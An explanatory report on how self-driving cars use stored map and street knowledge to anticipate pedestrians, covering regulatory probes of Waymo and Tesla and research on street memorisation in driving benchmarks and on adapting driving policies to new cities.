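NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 28 January. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. NHTSA can close the case at this stage or move to a fuller engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall. The NTSB can't order a recall, but it intends to issue safety recommendations. In its preliminary report of 3 March, it said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation. California's DMV and Highway Patrol have also met Waymo to review the collision, according to KQED.

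Neither federal agency appears to have reached a conclusion. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), published on 9 November, covers a separate inquiry and mentions the January investigation without giving an outcome.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for information that could settle much of the dispute about caution. It requested video of the collision, the car's speed, acceleration and planned path, and the paths the software predicted for other road users. These should show whether the car was accelerating past the queue. The agency also asked how the cars detect children and groups of children, how Waymo identifies school zones and their speed limits, and whether its approach to these zones varies by location. The answers to these questions are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

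## Speed and hazard knowledge tied to particular streets

A car can use stored information about a street to predict that a child might appear and slow down in advance. Someone has to record the street first. Engineers then put some of this information in maps deliberately, and a network can memorise more during training without anyone intending it to.

### High-definition maps

Waymo treats its high-definition maps as a "prior", meaning information the car has before its sensors record anything. The car uses the map alongside its cameras, lidar and radar, and Waymo says the map helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Because the map already stores the permanent layout, the computer can use its processing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The company also says maps speed up its safety checks in a new area, so it can offer driverless rides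 there from the first trip.

The main benefit for pedestrians is that a car with a map can slow down early for a crosswalk that a parked lorry hides or whose paint has worn away.

One objection to conventional maps is that people have to label them and keep them up to date, which is expensive, as Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *MapLightning*. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) note in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* that the car must also locate itself precisely. If it misjudges its position by 3 m sideways, it may treat part of the pavement as its own lane. Both groups study an alternative called online mapping, in which a network draws the lanes, road edges and crossings from sensor data as the car drives.

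Mobileye's *HD Maps vs AV Maps* (2021) argues that conventional maps record far more than a car needs but leave out how to drive on the road. The company says a car needs accurate information only within about 200 m, including which traffic light applies to its lane and where to stop at a junction for a clear view. Mobileye was promoting its own map, the Roadbook, so it had a commercial interest in the argument.

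Musk has long promised that Tesla's cars will be able to drive anywhere. But a few months before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, he told investors there was "some value to having a localized set of parameters for different regions and localities". Hawkins, in *Elon Musk's robotaxi fantasy is starting to unravel*, interprets this as accepting geographic limits on the service. In machine learning, "parameters" usually means a network's adjustable values, so Musk may instead have meant tuning the software separately for each region. Either way, he conceded that location matters, but his remark doesn't show that Tesla stores information about individual streets.

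### Maps of usual speeds

Mobileye builds the Roadbook from data that ordinary cars with its equipment upload as they drive. The map records kerbs and crosswalks, as well as where traffic often backs up and how fast it commonly travels on each stretch of road, "notwithstanding the posted speed limit".

A record of usual speeds can reflect local drivers' caution even if nobody has written down the reason for it. Suppose drivers on a narrow street with a 25 mph limit usually drive at 17 mph because children often run out between the parked cars. A self-driving car that copies their speed benefits from their caution on its first visit, because other people's cars collected the data. A street can be new to a robotaxi company but well covered by the map it uses.

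However, the record doesn't show whether drivers slow down on a street out of caution or habit. They may be watching for children, or they may still be slowing for a pothole that the council repaired last week.

### A map of past pedestrian sightings

A map can also record the pedestrians themselves. Greer, Rakla and colleagues built such a system at the University of California San Diego and describe it in *CHAMP* (2023). It warns human drivers that pedestrians are likely nearby, and the researchers suggest that self-driving cars could use it too.

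The software divides a car's GPS record into one-second intervals. For each interval, it counts the pedestrians on camera and stores the count with the car's median position. Repeated trips add more of these points, which the software groups into clusters. When a car later drives through the area, the software finds the nearest stored point ahead and warns the driver if that point is closer than the car's stopping distance.

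The stopping distance includes an adjustable safety margin. Greer and colleagues assume a friction coefficient of 0.7, equivalent to braking at about 6.9 m/s², which is close to the figure used in earlier examples. At 25 mph, with a driver reaction time of 1.5 seconds and no safety margin, the warning would come about 26 m before the stored point.

This method is simple, but it locates people only roughly because it stores the car's position rather than the pedestrian's. It also measures distance in a straight line and treats anything within 90 degrees of the car's heading as ahead, so people seen on a parallel street could trigger a warning.

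The team recorded 10,000 ten-second clips around San Diego with a forward-facing camera, and limited the data to one district, La Jolla, so that the map would cover it well. People marked every pedestrian by hand, which kept a detector's mistakes out of the map. The researchers made three test drives through areas they had already visited, at different times and from different directions. One test clip shows a blind right turn, one shows pedestrians hidden by vehicles before they cross, and one was recorded in the dark.

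At its best, CHAMP gave no needless warnings (100% precision) but missed a quarter of the situations that called for one (75% recall). With only three clips, one more miss could change the recall substantially. Recall fell when the software checked for nearby points less often, because at intervals of 5 m it could pass some of them between checks.

Greer and colleagues estimate that the system could help in 44,315 of the 61,285 pedestrian deaths and injuries recorded in the United States in 2020. They assume 90% effectiveness, which is higher than the recall they measured, and don't account for streets missing from the map.

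### Streets with no record

CHAMP gives no warning on a street that no car has mapped or on one where hundreds of cars have passed without detecting anyone. The driver can't tell these cases apart, although only the second is evidence that the street is quiet.

A map can separate them by storing the number of trips as well as the sightings. One simple way to do this, with numbers invented for illustration, is to start every street with 20 imaginary trips, one of which met a pedestrian. If real cars have made n trips and met a pedestrian on s of them, the estimated chance of meeting one is

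(s + 1) / (n + 20)

| Street | Trips | Trips that met a pedestrian | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never visited | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Often visited, quiet | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Often visited, busy | 200 | 60 | 28% |

With no data, the estimate is the starting value of 5%, and each trip moves it towards the street's own record. Engineers can choose a better starting value based on similar streets elsewhere, such as a higher one near schools. That would be general knowledge about schools, so it would work in a neighbourhood where the company has never driven.

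### How expectations affect detection

The expected number of pedestrians can also affect how the car interprets weak evidence. Suppose the camera records a dim shape that is 50 times as likely to appear when a person is there as when nobody is. Bayes' rule combines this with the chance of a person before the shape appeared:

odds after = strength of evidence × odds before

On a street where the chance beforehand was 1 in 100, the odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 50 gives 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. On a street where the chance was 1 in 10,000, the same shape gives odds of 50 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.5%. These numbers are invented too.

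| Chance of a person beforehand | Strength of evidence | Chance of a person afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 to 1 | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 to 1 | 0.5% |

If the car slows down whenever the chance is above 5%, it will slow down on the first street and keep going on the second. Both decisions can be sensible. If the 1 in 10,000 figure is right, a car that slowed down for every such shape on the second street would slow down about 200 times for each real person.

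A low expectation of pedestrians delays the car's response. To reach 34% on the quiet street, the car would need evidence of about 5,000 to 1. A second frame with equally strong, independent evidence would raise the total to 2,500 to 1 and the probability to 20%. At ten frames a second, waiting for that frame would take only a tenth of a second, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 1 m. But successive frames are rarely independent, so the delay could be much longer.

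Expectations hardly matter when a person is in plain view. If the evidence favours a person being there by a million to one, the probability that someone is there is 99% even on the quiet street. Expectations matter most for people who are already hard to detect.

A network can have the same bias without doing this calculation explicitly. If its training pictures contain many people at crosswalks and almost none on slip roads, it can learn to give a dim figure a lower score on a slip road than at a crosswalk. The software in the Tempe crash had an extreme version of this bias written into its rules, which assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk.

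### When stored knowledge is wrong

When roadworks close the pavement, people may walk in what the map shows as a traffic lane. If the stored chance of a person there is still 1 in 10,000 when the true chance has risen to 1 in 100, the car will calculate a 0.5% chance that the dim shape is a person, instead of 34%. Waymo says it updates its maps continuously, and its sensors can record barriers and cones. Its cars still drove into active construction zones repeatedly, which led to California's freeway ban. The published reasons for the ban don't establish whether outdated maps contributed to these incidents.

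Lists of false alarms carry a similar risk. A company could store the location of a bridge that makes its radar report an obstacle, so that its cars don't brake there unnecessarily. If the software then ignores all radar signals from stationary objects there, it could also ignore a broken-down car under the bridge or the driver standing beside it.

A map that stores a single value for each street can't show how conditions change during the day. Suppose a tenth of the traffic passes a school at 15 mph during drop-off and pick-up, and the rest passes at 25 mph at other times. The average is 24 mph, which is far too fast when children are arriving. Greer and colleagues therefore suggest varying CHAMP's warnings by time of day, with school zones as one of their examples. A fixed timetable would still miss school holidays, early closing and evening concerts, so the car can't rely on it alone.

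Usual speeds can also be dangerous or illegal. If most drivers do 35 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit, a car that copies them needs about 25 m to stop, compared with 14.5 m at the limit, on the assumptions used earlier. A simple safeguard is to use the stored speed only when it is below the limit, so that the car copies local caution but not speeding. However, a car driving 10 mph slower than everyone else will hold up traffic and encourage risky overtaking. Mobileye doesn't explain how a car should weigh the usual speed against the legal one.

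### The petition about Tesla robotaxis in school zones

NHTSA is considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency received it on 23 September 2026 and opened a file on 9 October, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, which relays a report by Electrek. The petition covers 2026-model Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles by NHTSA's estimate.

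The evidence so far is thin. The petitioner supplied links to three social media videos. The file lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries, according to La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026). One was reported to the agency's defects office and the other three come from social media, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*.

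NHTSA is still deciding whether to open a formal defect investigation, although AutoSpies already calls the case a probe. La Opinión stresses that opening the file doesn't imply that Tesla broke any rules. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny it, which puts the deadline around 21 January 2027. If it grants the petition, it will open a formal investigation.

Even if the videos show what the petitioner says, the cause is unknown. The software may have had no record of the school zone or the wrong hours for it. The cameras may have missed a sign or a flashing light. The driving policy may have learned from human drivers who speed past schools, or Tesla may have allowed it to drive somewhat above the limit. UA.News notes that videos from the June 2025 launch in Austin also showed robotaxis exceeding the posted limit. That would fit a general tendency to speed better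 than missing or incorrect school-zone data, but those videos are more than a year older than the petition.

The risk in an unfamiliar neighbourhood depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is a missing record, the problem affects only school zones that aren't in the records, and Tesla could fix it by adding them. If the cars fail to read the signs, the problem could appear at any school. Testers could find out which cause is responsible by driving the same car through several school zones, some in its records and some not, both when the lower limit applies and when it doesn't.

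### Driving from memories of a street

A Bosch experiment tested how well a driving policy can do with knowledge of a place but no view of the road. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) started with DrivoR, an end-to-end model that plans from camera images. They ran its vision network on the training drives and stored its numerical outputs as memories, along with the position of each scene. They then replaced the policy's camera images with up to ten memories from within 20 m of the car, each from a different drive. The memories could include information about a crosswalk or how crowded the place usually is, but not about a pedestrian who was there during the test.

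The researchers used NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from recorded drives. The policy gets the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulation then scores the plan from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving comfortably. In every version below, the policy also gets the car's speed and acceleration and a route command.

| Information about the surroundings | Score |
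|---|---|
| Camera images | 93.7 |
| Memories of the place | 91.1 |
| High-definition map | 86.6 |
| None | 72.9 |

The policy with memories scored nearly as well as the one with cameras, although it had no information about the traffic around it. Löwens and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the car's speed and acceleration at the start often show that the human driver was already braking, and a remembered crosswalk makes the policy more likely to keep braking. Second, the policy drove more slowly where traffic is usually dense, which prevented many collisions within the four seconds. Memories may have worked better than the high-definition map because the map doesn't record how dense traffic usually is.

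Slowing down in crowded places is what engineers would want from place knowledge, but tests that required a reaction showed that it can't replace detection. In a small set of 21 tests, researchers inserted extra road users into recorded scenes. The policy with memories scored 28.1, compared with 53.8 for the policy with cameras and 39.2 for the one with neither. In a separate simulator with longer trips, where the car's actions affected what happened next, the policy with memories completed 9.5% of routes successfully and the policy with cameras completed 30.5%.

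A high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a car will brake for a pedestrian, because a driving policy could get most of that score by recognising where it is and driving cautiously there.

### Maps that networks memorise by accident

Löwens and colleagues supplied the memories deliberately. When a network memorises streets by accident, a careless test will reward it for doing so.

Lilja and colleagues found this in online mapping. Most research on the task uses nuScenes, whose thousand short recordings cover only about 5 square kilometres. Its creators divided the recordings into training and test parts by time, which prevents a parked van from appearing in the same place in both, but the recording cars drove the same streets repeatedly. In the original split, 79.4% of the validation scenes, used to check a network during development, lie within 5 m of a training scene, as do 85.5% of the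 final test scenes. A network can score well on such scenes by recognising the buildings and reproducing the map it learned there.

To prevent this, Lilja and colleagues made a geographic split, which assigns whole areas to either training or testing and reduces the overlap to about 1%. They made a similar split for Argoverse 2, a dataset covering about 17 square kilometres of six American cities. The table shows their results for a network called MapTRv2, and more recent results from Zheng and colleagues for their network, MapLightning. The scores are mean average precision for lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings.

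| Network | Dataset | Original split | Geographic split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 (2023) | nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 |
| MapTRv2 (2023) | Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 |
| MapLightning (2026) | nuScenes | 77.7 | 35.3 |
| MapLightning (2026) | Argoverse 2 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

On nuScenes, both networks lost more than half their score when tested on streets that were not in the training data. They lost much less on Argoverse 2, probably because its training set contains more streets. The geographic tests use different scenes from the original tests, so differences in difficulty may explain some of each drop.

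Another experiment gives more direct evidence of memorisation. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, where the training and test streets overlap, but by at most 0.7 points on the geographic split, where they don't.

In one example, a network trained on the original split drew a side road that was not visible in any camera image. It used only the current images, so the road can't have come from an earlier frame. A network of the same design trained on the geographic split did not draw the road.

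On a street that the company already serves, a memorised map could help the car in the same way as a high-definition map. But it is harder to correct if the city moves a crosswalk, and engineers may not realise how much the network depends on it until they send the car somewhere new.

### Memorised streets in driving scores

A wrong map matters for safety only if it changes how the car drives. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined this in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, using the NAVSIM benchmark, where 89.6% of the original test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Their geographic split reduces that overlap to 0.2% but includes all four of the benchmark's cities in both training and testing, so it measures how a policy handles new streets in familiar cities, which is easier than handling a wholly new city.

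They trained each policy twice, once on each split, and compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version trained on those scenes, but the version trained on the original split had often trained on other drives through the same places. One of the four policies, Ego-MLP, has no cameras or other sensors and plans from the car's own motion. It can't recognise a place, so its drop in performance gives an idea of how much the two training sets differ in other ways.

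| Policy | Original training | Geographic training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

The researchers then divided the scenes by whether an original training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction. The original version of DiffusionDrive led by 6.9 points at places with such a drive and by 0.7 points at the others, which could be due to chance. The original version of DrivoR led by 4.0 points at visited places and 0.3 at the rest. The original training had given these policies an advantage only on streets they had seen.

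Most of the few-point loss came from complete failures, in which a plan scores zero because, for example, it takes the car off the road. The share of scenes with a zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. Not every zero means serious danger. In one Pittsburgh scene, two policies planned a path a few decimetres too far left on a narrow road, and their scores fell from 98 to zero.

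Leaving the road was the largest cause of the loss. Collisions on the road accounted for about 1.4 points of it for both DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, 0.5 points for the policy without sensors, and none for DrivoR.

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also learn to draw a map, so Poh and colleagues could check for memorised roads. About 65% of the mapped area was outside the camera images or hidden behind something. The researchers measured the overlap between the predicted and real road, where 1 is a perfect match. With original training, DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible ground and 0.65 on hidden ground. With geographic training, it scored 0.54 and 0.48. The original version drew roads it couldn't see almost as accurately as those it could, although it used only sensor data from the current moment.

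Removing the map-drawing task didn't stop policies from doing worse on new streets. DiffusionDrive's drop in score stayed at about 5.5 points, and Latent TransFuser's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which has no such task, also did worse on new streets. Policies can therefore memorise places just by learning to drive through them.

### Conflicting results from Pittsburgh

Löwens and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested it on Pittsburgh scenes from a newer version of NAVSIM. DrivoR's score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In a simulator, removing two towns from the training data barely changed the driving score in those towns. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain the policy's performance.

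Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, using recorded scenes from the older benchmark. Both policies lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The policy without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

Two differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. The newer benchmark adds artificial views from positions away from the recorded path, where remembering the usual route may help less. The experiments also tested different policies, and Poh and colleagues didn't repeat the Pittsburgh test with DrivoR. DrivoR was one of the policies that did worse on new streets in their main experiment, but its performance dropped the least among the three policies that use cameras.

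The evidence for memorisation on recorded scenes is strong, because it appears in three policies and is concentrated where a training drive had passed. Its effect on a car on a real road is less certain. Real cars drift from the paths in their training data, as in the artificial views, but they also return to the same streets far more often than the cars that recorded these datasets.

### What this means for pedestrians

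These studies provide more evidence about roads than about pedestrians. Poh and colleagues counted collisions and close approaches to other objects without separating pedestrians from vehicles.

Of the things they measured, pedestrian crossings are the closest to street-specific hazards. On nuScenes, SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, scored 49.9 for mapping crossings under the original split and 19.5 under the geographic one. MapLightning did better, but its score still fell from 76.5 to 41.0. A car that fails to detect a crossing loses a cue for predicting that someone will step out, unless a high-definition map shows the crossing.

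SparseDrive's combined detection score for people, vehicles and other objects fell from 41.8 to 32.8, and the share of its plans that led to a collision rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. The two splits use different test scenes, so memorisation may not explain the whole decline. Zheng and colleagues argue that overlap matters less for moving objects than for fixed ones. This is plausible, because a pedestrian in a test scene was probably not there during the training drive. But the background was there, and a network that has learned what an empty street looks like may pick out a person on it more easily. Measuring this effect would require applying the method Poh and colleagues used for driving scores to the miss rate for pedestrians.

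## What happens when driving software is moved to a new city

On new streets in a familiar city, the lanes, signals and habits of road users are still like those in the software's training data. In a new city these can differ too, and in a new country traffic may drive on the other side of the road.

### What changes between cities

Road layout matters to pedestrians because a car that misjudges the edge of a narrow road can end up on the pavement. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a policy trained in Boston controlled cars on a street in Singapore, where lanes are often narrower. Two of the cars drifted off the road within 2.4 seconds.

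Whether traffic keeps left or right affects which pedestrians are most urgent. Where traffic keeps right, someone who steps off the right-hand kerb is in the car's lane almost at once, while someone coming from the left has to cross the oncoming lane first. Crossing a 3.5 m lane at 1.5 m/s takes 2.3 seconds. In Singapore traffic keeps left, so a pedestrian stepping off the left-hand kerb reaches the car's lane sooner. A policy that learned in Boston to react faster to people on the right could brake too late for that pedestrian.

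Traffic rules also differ between cities. Most American cities let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, so a turning car may cross a crosswalk while people are using it. Many countries forbid such turns. Engineers can give the software written rules directly. Wang and colleagues describe a system called LLaDA that uses a large language model to interpret the local traffic code and correct plans that break it. They argue that this approach works less well for behaviour that depends on the shape of the road, which traffic codes don't describe.

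Yielding habits are even harder to write down. In a city where drivers nearly always stop at crosswalks, many people may step out in front of an approaching car. In a second city, where drivers rarely stop, most people may wait at the kerb. Software trained in the second city could underestimate the risk of someone stepping out in the first, just as it could after training with simulated pedestrians who step out too rarely. Software trained in the first city would stop in the second for people who had no intention of crossing, and drivers behind might not expect it to.

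The evidence on real cities mostly concerns vehicles. Wang and colleagues cite work by Vasudevan and colleagues, who found significant differences in behaviour between the cities in nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. They also cite *UniTraj*, which found that even leading networks for predicting vehicles' paths perform worse in new cities. A network that predicts pedestrians' movements could have the same problem.

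### A planner trained only in Boston

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, measured how a complete driving plan changes between cities. They trained the end-to-end model SparseDrive on the Boston recordings in nuScenes, which make up 55.8% of the dataset's training set, and tested it in Boston and in three districts of Singapore. Testing in Singapore measures zero-shot transfer, meaning the model had not been trained on data from the new place.

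| Test location | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The path error, which is the average distance between the model's planned position and the human driver's actual position over the next three seconds, was about twice as large in Singapore as in Boston. The collision rate, which is the share of plans that would have hit something in the recording, was 10 to 51 times as high in Singapore, but those ratios mean little because the Boston rate is so small. The nuScenes validation set contains about 6,000 moments. If half are from Boston, one plan that collides at one of the three times the researchers averaged over (one, two and three seconds ahead) gives a rate of 0.011%, so the whole Boston result could come from a single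 plan.

The differences within Singapore are more informative, because all three districts have the same traffic laws and drive on the same side of the road. Even so, the collision rate in Holland Village was five times that in Queenstown. One-North and Queenstown had almost the same path error, but their collision rates were 0.45% and 0.10%. A good result in one district of a new city may therefore not hold in another, and a small path error doesn't guarantee few collisions.

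Some of the gap between the Boston and Singapore results may have causes other than the change of city. The Boston test scenes probably lie on streets that also appear in the training data, which inflates the score there. The Singapore districts may also be harder for any planner. Fang and colleagues separately picked out scenes with strong interactions between road users, which made up less than 5% of the Singapore test data. The Boston-trained model's collision rate in those scenes was 1.15%, so a district with more of them would have a higher rate even if the software performed equally well everywhere.

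### What the collision rates measure

These are open-loop tests, so the planner never controls the car. At each recorded moment, it receives the sensor data and produces a plan, which the researchers compare with the recording. At the next moment, the car is still where the human driver took it, regardless of the plan.

If the human driver in a recording brakes gently for a pedestrian, at 2 m/s², while the model plans to hold its speed, the plan is 1, 4 and 9 m ahead of the real car after one, two and three seconds, an average error of 4.7 m. If this happens in one of every 1,000 moments, it adds only about half a centimetre to the overall path error, whereas planning half a metre too far to the left everywhere adds 50 cm. An increase in overall path error from 0.61 to 1.06 m could therefore come from a serious failure to brake in about a tenth of the scenes, or from slightly misplaced paths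 in all of them.

The collision rate is closer to what matters for safety, but it can't be converted into crashes per mile. If a car made two plans a second and 0.45% of them ended in a collision, it would crash about every two minutes. A real car replaces each plan before carrying out much of it, so many bad plans do no harm. But small errors can add up once the software is in control, and an open-loop test removes them by returning the car to the human driver's position.

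The test also leaves out most of what makes driving cautious. It takes the starting speed from the human driver, so it doesn't show whether the software would have slowed down as it approached a row of parked cars. It covers only the next three seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 34 m. The pedestrians are recorded, so they don't react to what the model plans.

Studies differ in whether their collision rates include pedestrians. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) counts only collisions with surrounding vehicles, so its rate can't show whether a plan would hit a pedestrian. Fang and colleagues don't separate collisions by type of road user.

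### Learning from similar scenes

RoCA is a method for making a planner more reliable in new cities. The base planner turns each scene into a string of numbers describing the situation of the car and each nearby vehicle. RoCA learns 7,168 reference strings and pairs each one with a path from recorded human driving. For a new scene, it finds similar reference strings and combines their paths.

The mathematical tool is a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown value from known values at similar points and also computes how uncertain the estimate is. With a single reference scene, and leaving out a small term for noise, it reduces to

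predicted path = average path + k × (reference path − average path)

uncertainty = 1 − k²

where k is the similarity between the scenes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the average path covers 30 m in the next three seconds, while in the reference scene the driver slowed for someone crossing and covered only 12 m. A new scene with a similarity of 0.9 gives a predicted path of 13.8 m and an uncertainty of 0.19. With a similarity of 0.2, the prediction is 26.4 m and the uncertainty 0.96.

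In a very unfamiliar scene, the prediction returns to the average, which here means hardly slowing down. The high uncertainty is a sign that the prediction is unreliable. A car could respond by driving more slowly, but Yasarla and colleagues use the uncertainty in training, to decide how much weight a prediction gets and which scenes from the new city are most worth labelling.

They tested the method on nuScenes in both directions between Boston and Singapore. The table shows the results for a small version of SparseDrive.

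| Training | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| First city only | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 1.014 m, 0.241% |
| First city only, with RoCA | 0.791 m, 0.154% | 0.886 m, 0.156% |
| RoCA, plus images from the new city | 0.711 m, 0.132% | 0.688 m, 0.115% |
| Ordinary training, plus recorded paths from the new city | 0.544 m, 0.114% | 0.671 m, 0.122% |
| RoCA, plus recorded paths from the new city | 0.492 m, 0.096% | 0.511 m, 0.104% |

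The figures can't be compared with those of Fang and colleagues, who also used SparseDrive but followed a different evaluation procedure. All the rows in the table for one direction use the same test scenes, so the difficulty of the new city doesn't explain the differences between them. Ordinary training on local recordings cut the path error in Singapore by 40% and the collision rate by about a third. Much of the original error therefore came from a lack of local training, although some of the improvement may come from memorising streets, since the local recordings probably cover the same roads as the test.

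RoCA improved the planner even without any data from the new city, but local data helped more. With recorded paths for only 15% of the Singapore training scenes, chosen by uncertainty, RoCA reached a path error of 0.561 m and a collision rate of 0.102%, close to the results of ordinary training on all the scenes. When the researchers chose the 15% at random, the path error was 0.633 m and the collision rate was 0.126%.

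This suggests that a company entering a new city could record widely and then label the scenes where the software's uncertainty is highest. This approach would probably work well for an unusual junction. It is less dependable for a pedestrian the software has missed altogether, because without her the scene may resemble an ordinary empty street and the uncertainty may stay low.

### Adapting during the drive

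Fang and colleagues tried to avoid separate local training by adjusting the model as it processes each new image, a technique called test-time adaptation. Their method changes only about 0.1% of the network's values, and each adjustment takes an average of 20 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. The method uses two signals that require no human labels.

The first signal rewards confident perception. If the network gives an object a score of q, the method tries to reduce the entropy,

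H(q) = −q × ln q − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.5 and falls to zero when q is 0 or 1. A faint pedestrian with a score of 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61. Lowering her score to 0.1 reduces it to 0.33, so this signal on its own pushes the network towards deciding that nobody is there. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that confidence doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation.

The second signal compares the car's actual position with the position the model predicted for it a moment earlier. The method keeps an adjustment only if it would have made that prediction more accurate.

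Adaptation reduced both the collision rate and the path error in all three districts. The collision rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25% in One-North, from 0.10% to 0.06% in Queenstown and from 0.51% to 0.47% in Holland Village. The path error in One-North fell from 1.06 to 0.90 m, still well above the 0.61 m in Boston.

This test may overstate how useful the second signal is, because a human was driving when nuScenes was recorded. If the model planned to continue and the driver braked, the model could learn about local driving from the mismatch. A driverless car follows the software's own plan. If the software plans to continue past a pedestrian and the car does so, the prediction matches the motion, and the method has no mismatch to learn from.

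Fang and colleagues also ran five driving models on ten simulated routes where the models controlled the car. Adaptation raised the overall driving score of all five and reduced the number of routes with a collision for three, in the best case from seven to four. In one pedestrian crossing, the car slowed down earlier with adaptation. But the routes tested recovery from noisy camera images, not a move to another city. When the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the highest-scoring one.

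### Practising on the new city's map

A company can usually get a map of a city long before it has much driving data from there. Wang and colleagues built NOMAD, a method that uses the map to train a driving policy in a simulated copy of the city. They started with a policy that imitated human drivers in Boston and adapted it to Singapore without using any data on human driving there.

The software takes a section of the Singapore map and places vehicles on its lanes at random, using estimates of local speeds and traffic density. It gives each moving vehicle a goal further along the road. Copies of the same policy then drive all the moving vehicles at once, which is the self-play mentioned earlier, and the policy learns from all their experiences. At each step, a tenth of a second apart, a vehicle's reward is

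reward = 1 if it reaches its goal − 0.75 if it is in a collision − 0.75 if it is off the road

With only this reward, the policy might learn an efficient but strange way of driving. NOMAD therefore also penalises it for moving away from the original Boston policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

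Here p(a) is the probability that the original policy takes action a, and q(a) is the new policy's probability. Suppose the original policy brakes 20% of the time in some situation and continues 80% of the time. If the new policy brakes 10% of the time, D is 0.04. If it brakes only 1% of the time, D is 0.43. The penalty rises steeply when the new policy almost never takes an action that the original often took, so the new policy tends to keep useful habits from Boston unless dropping them would increase the reward substantially.

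Wang and colleagues tested the result on 800 nine-second scenes recorded in Singapore. A run succeeds if the vehicle gets within 2 m of its goal in that time.

| Policy tested in Singapore | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.5% |
| Imitation, trained in Boston | 42.3% |
| Imitation, trained in Singapore | 55.5% |
| NOMAD, from Boston to Singapore | 87.3% to 94.3% |

The range for NOMAD covers versions saved at different points in training. The more successful ones drove slightly less like humans. Recorded human driving scored only 88.3% when the researchers rounded it to the steps the policy can take, so a higher score doesn't mean NOMAD drives better than people.

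The rise from 42% to over 90% also reflects a large improvement in driving generally, not just recovery from the change of city. The Boston policy succeeded in only 55.8% of runs in Boston itself. Its success rate was about 14 percentage points lower in Singapore, and practice in simulation with NOMAD then raised it by around 50 points.

Where the policy practised still mattered. After the same kind of self-play in Boston, it did better in Singapore than the original policy but stayed well below NOMAD. Adding 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes to the training brought only a modest further gain, so the right map seems to have helped more than examples of local driving.

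Driving on the left was a small part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues flipped the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, as in Boston, the original policy's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. NOMAD also produced large gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, although traffic keeps right in both cities. Flipping the map evidently leaves differences in lane width, junctions and traffic.

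### Streets without pedestrians

A breakdown of the failed runs shows what the policy learned from its practice.

| Cause of failure | Before NOMAD | After NOMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road, with or without a collision | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Hit a vehicle without leaving the road | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Ran out of time without either | 20.5% | 6.5% |

About 35 of the 50 points came from staying on the road, 14 from reaching the goal in time, and less than one from avoiding collisions on the road. Staying on the road protects people on the pavement, but the experiment provides no evidence about yielding to people who cross.

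NOMAD's practice scenes contain moving and parked vehicles but no pedestrians, so the policy gets no practice at stopping for people in Singapore. A typical section of map includes 19 crosswalks, and if the policy's view of the road includes them, it could even learn that they are always empty. Training also pulls the policy towards the original one, but this can preserve a habit of yielding only if the original had one. It may not have, because Wang and colleagues describe its input as the car's own state, nearby vehicles and the road, not pedestrians.

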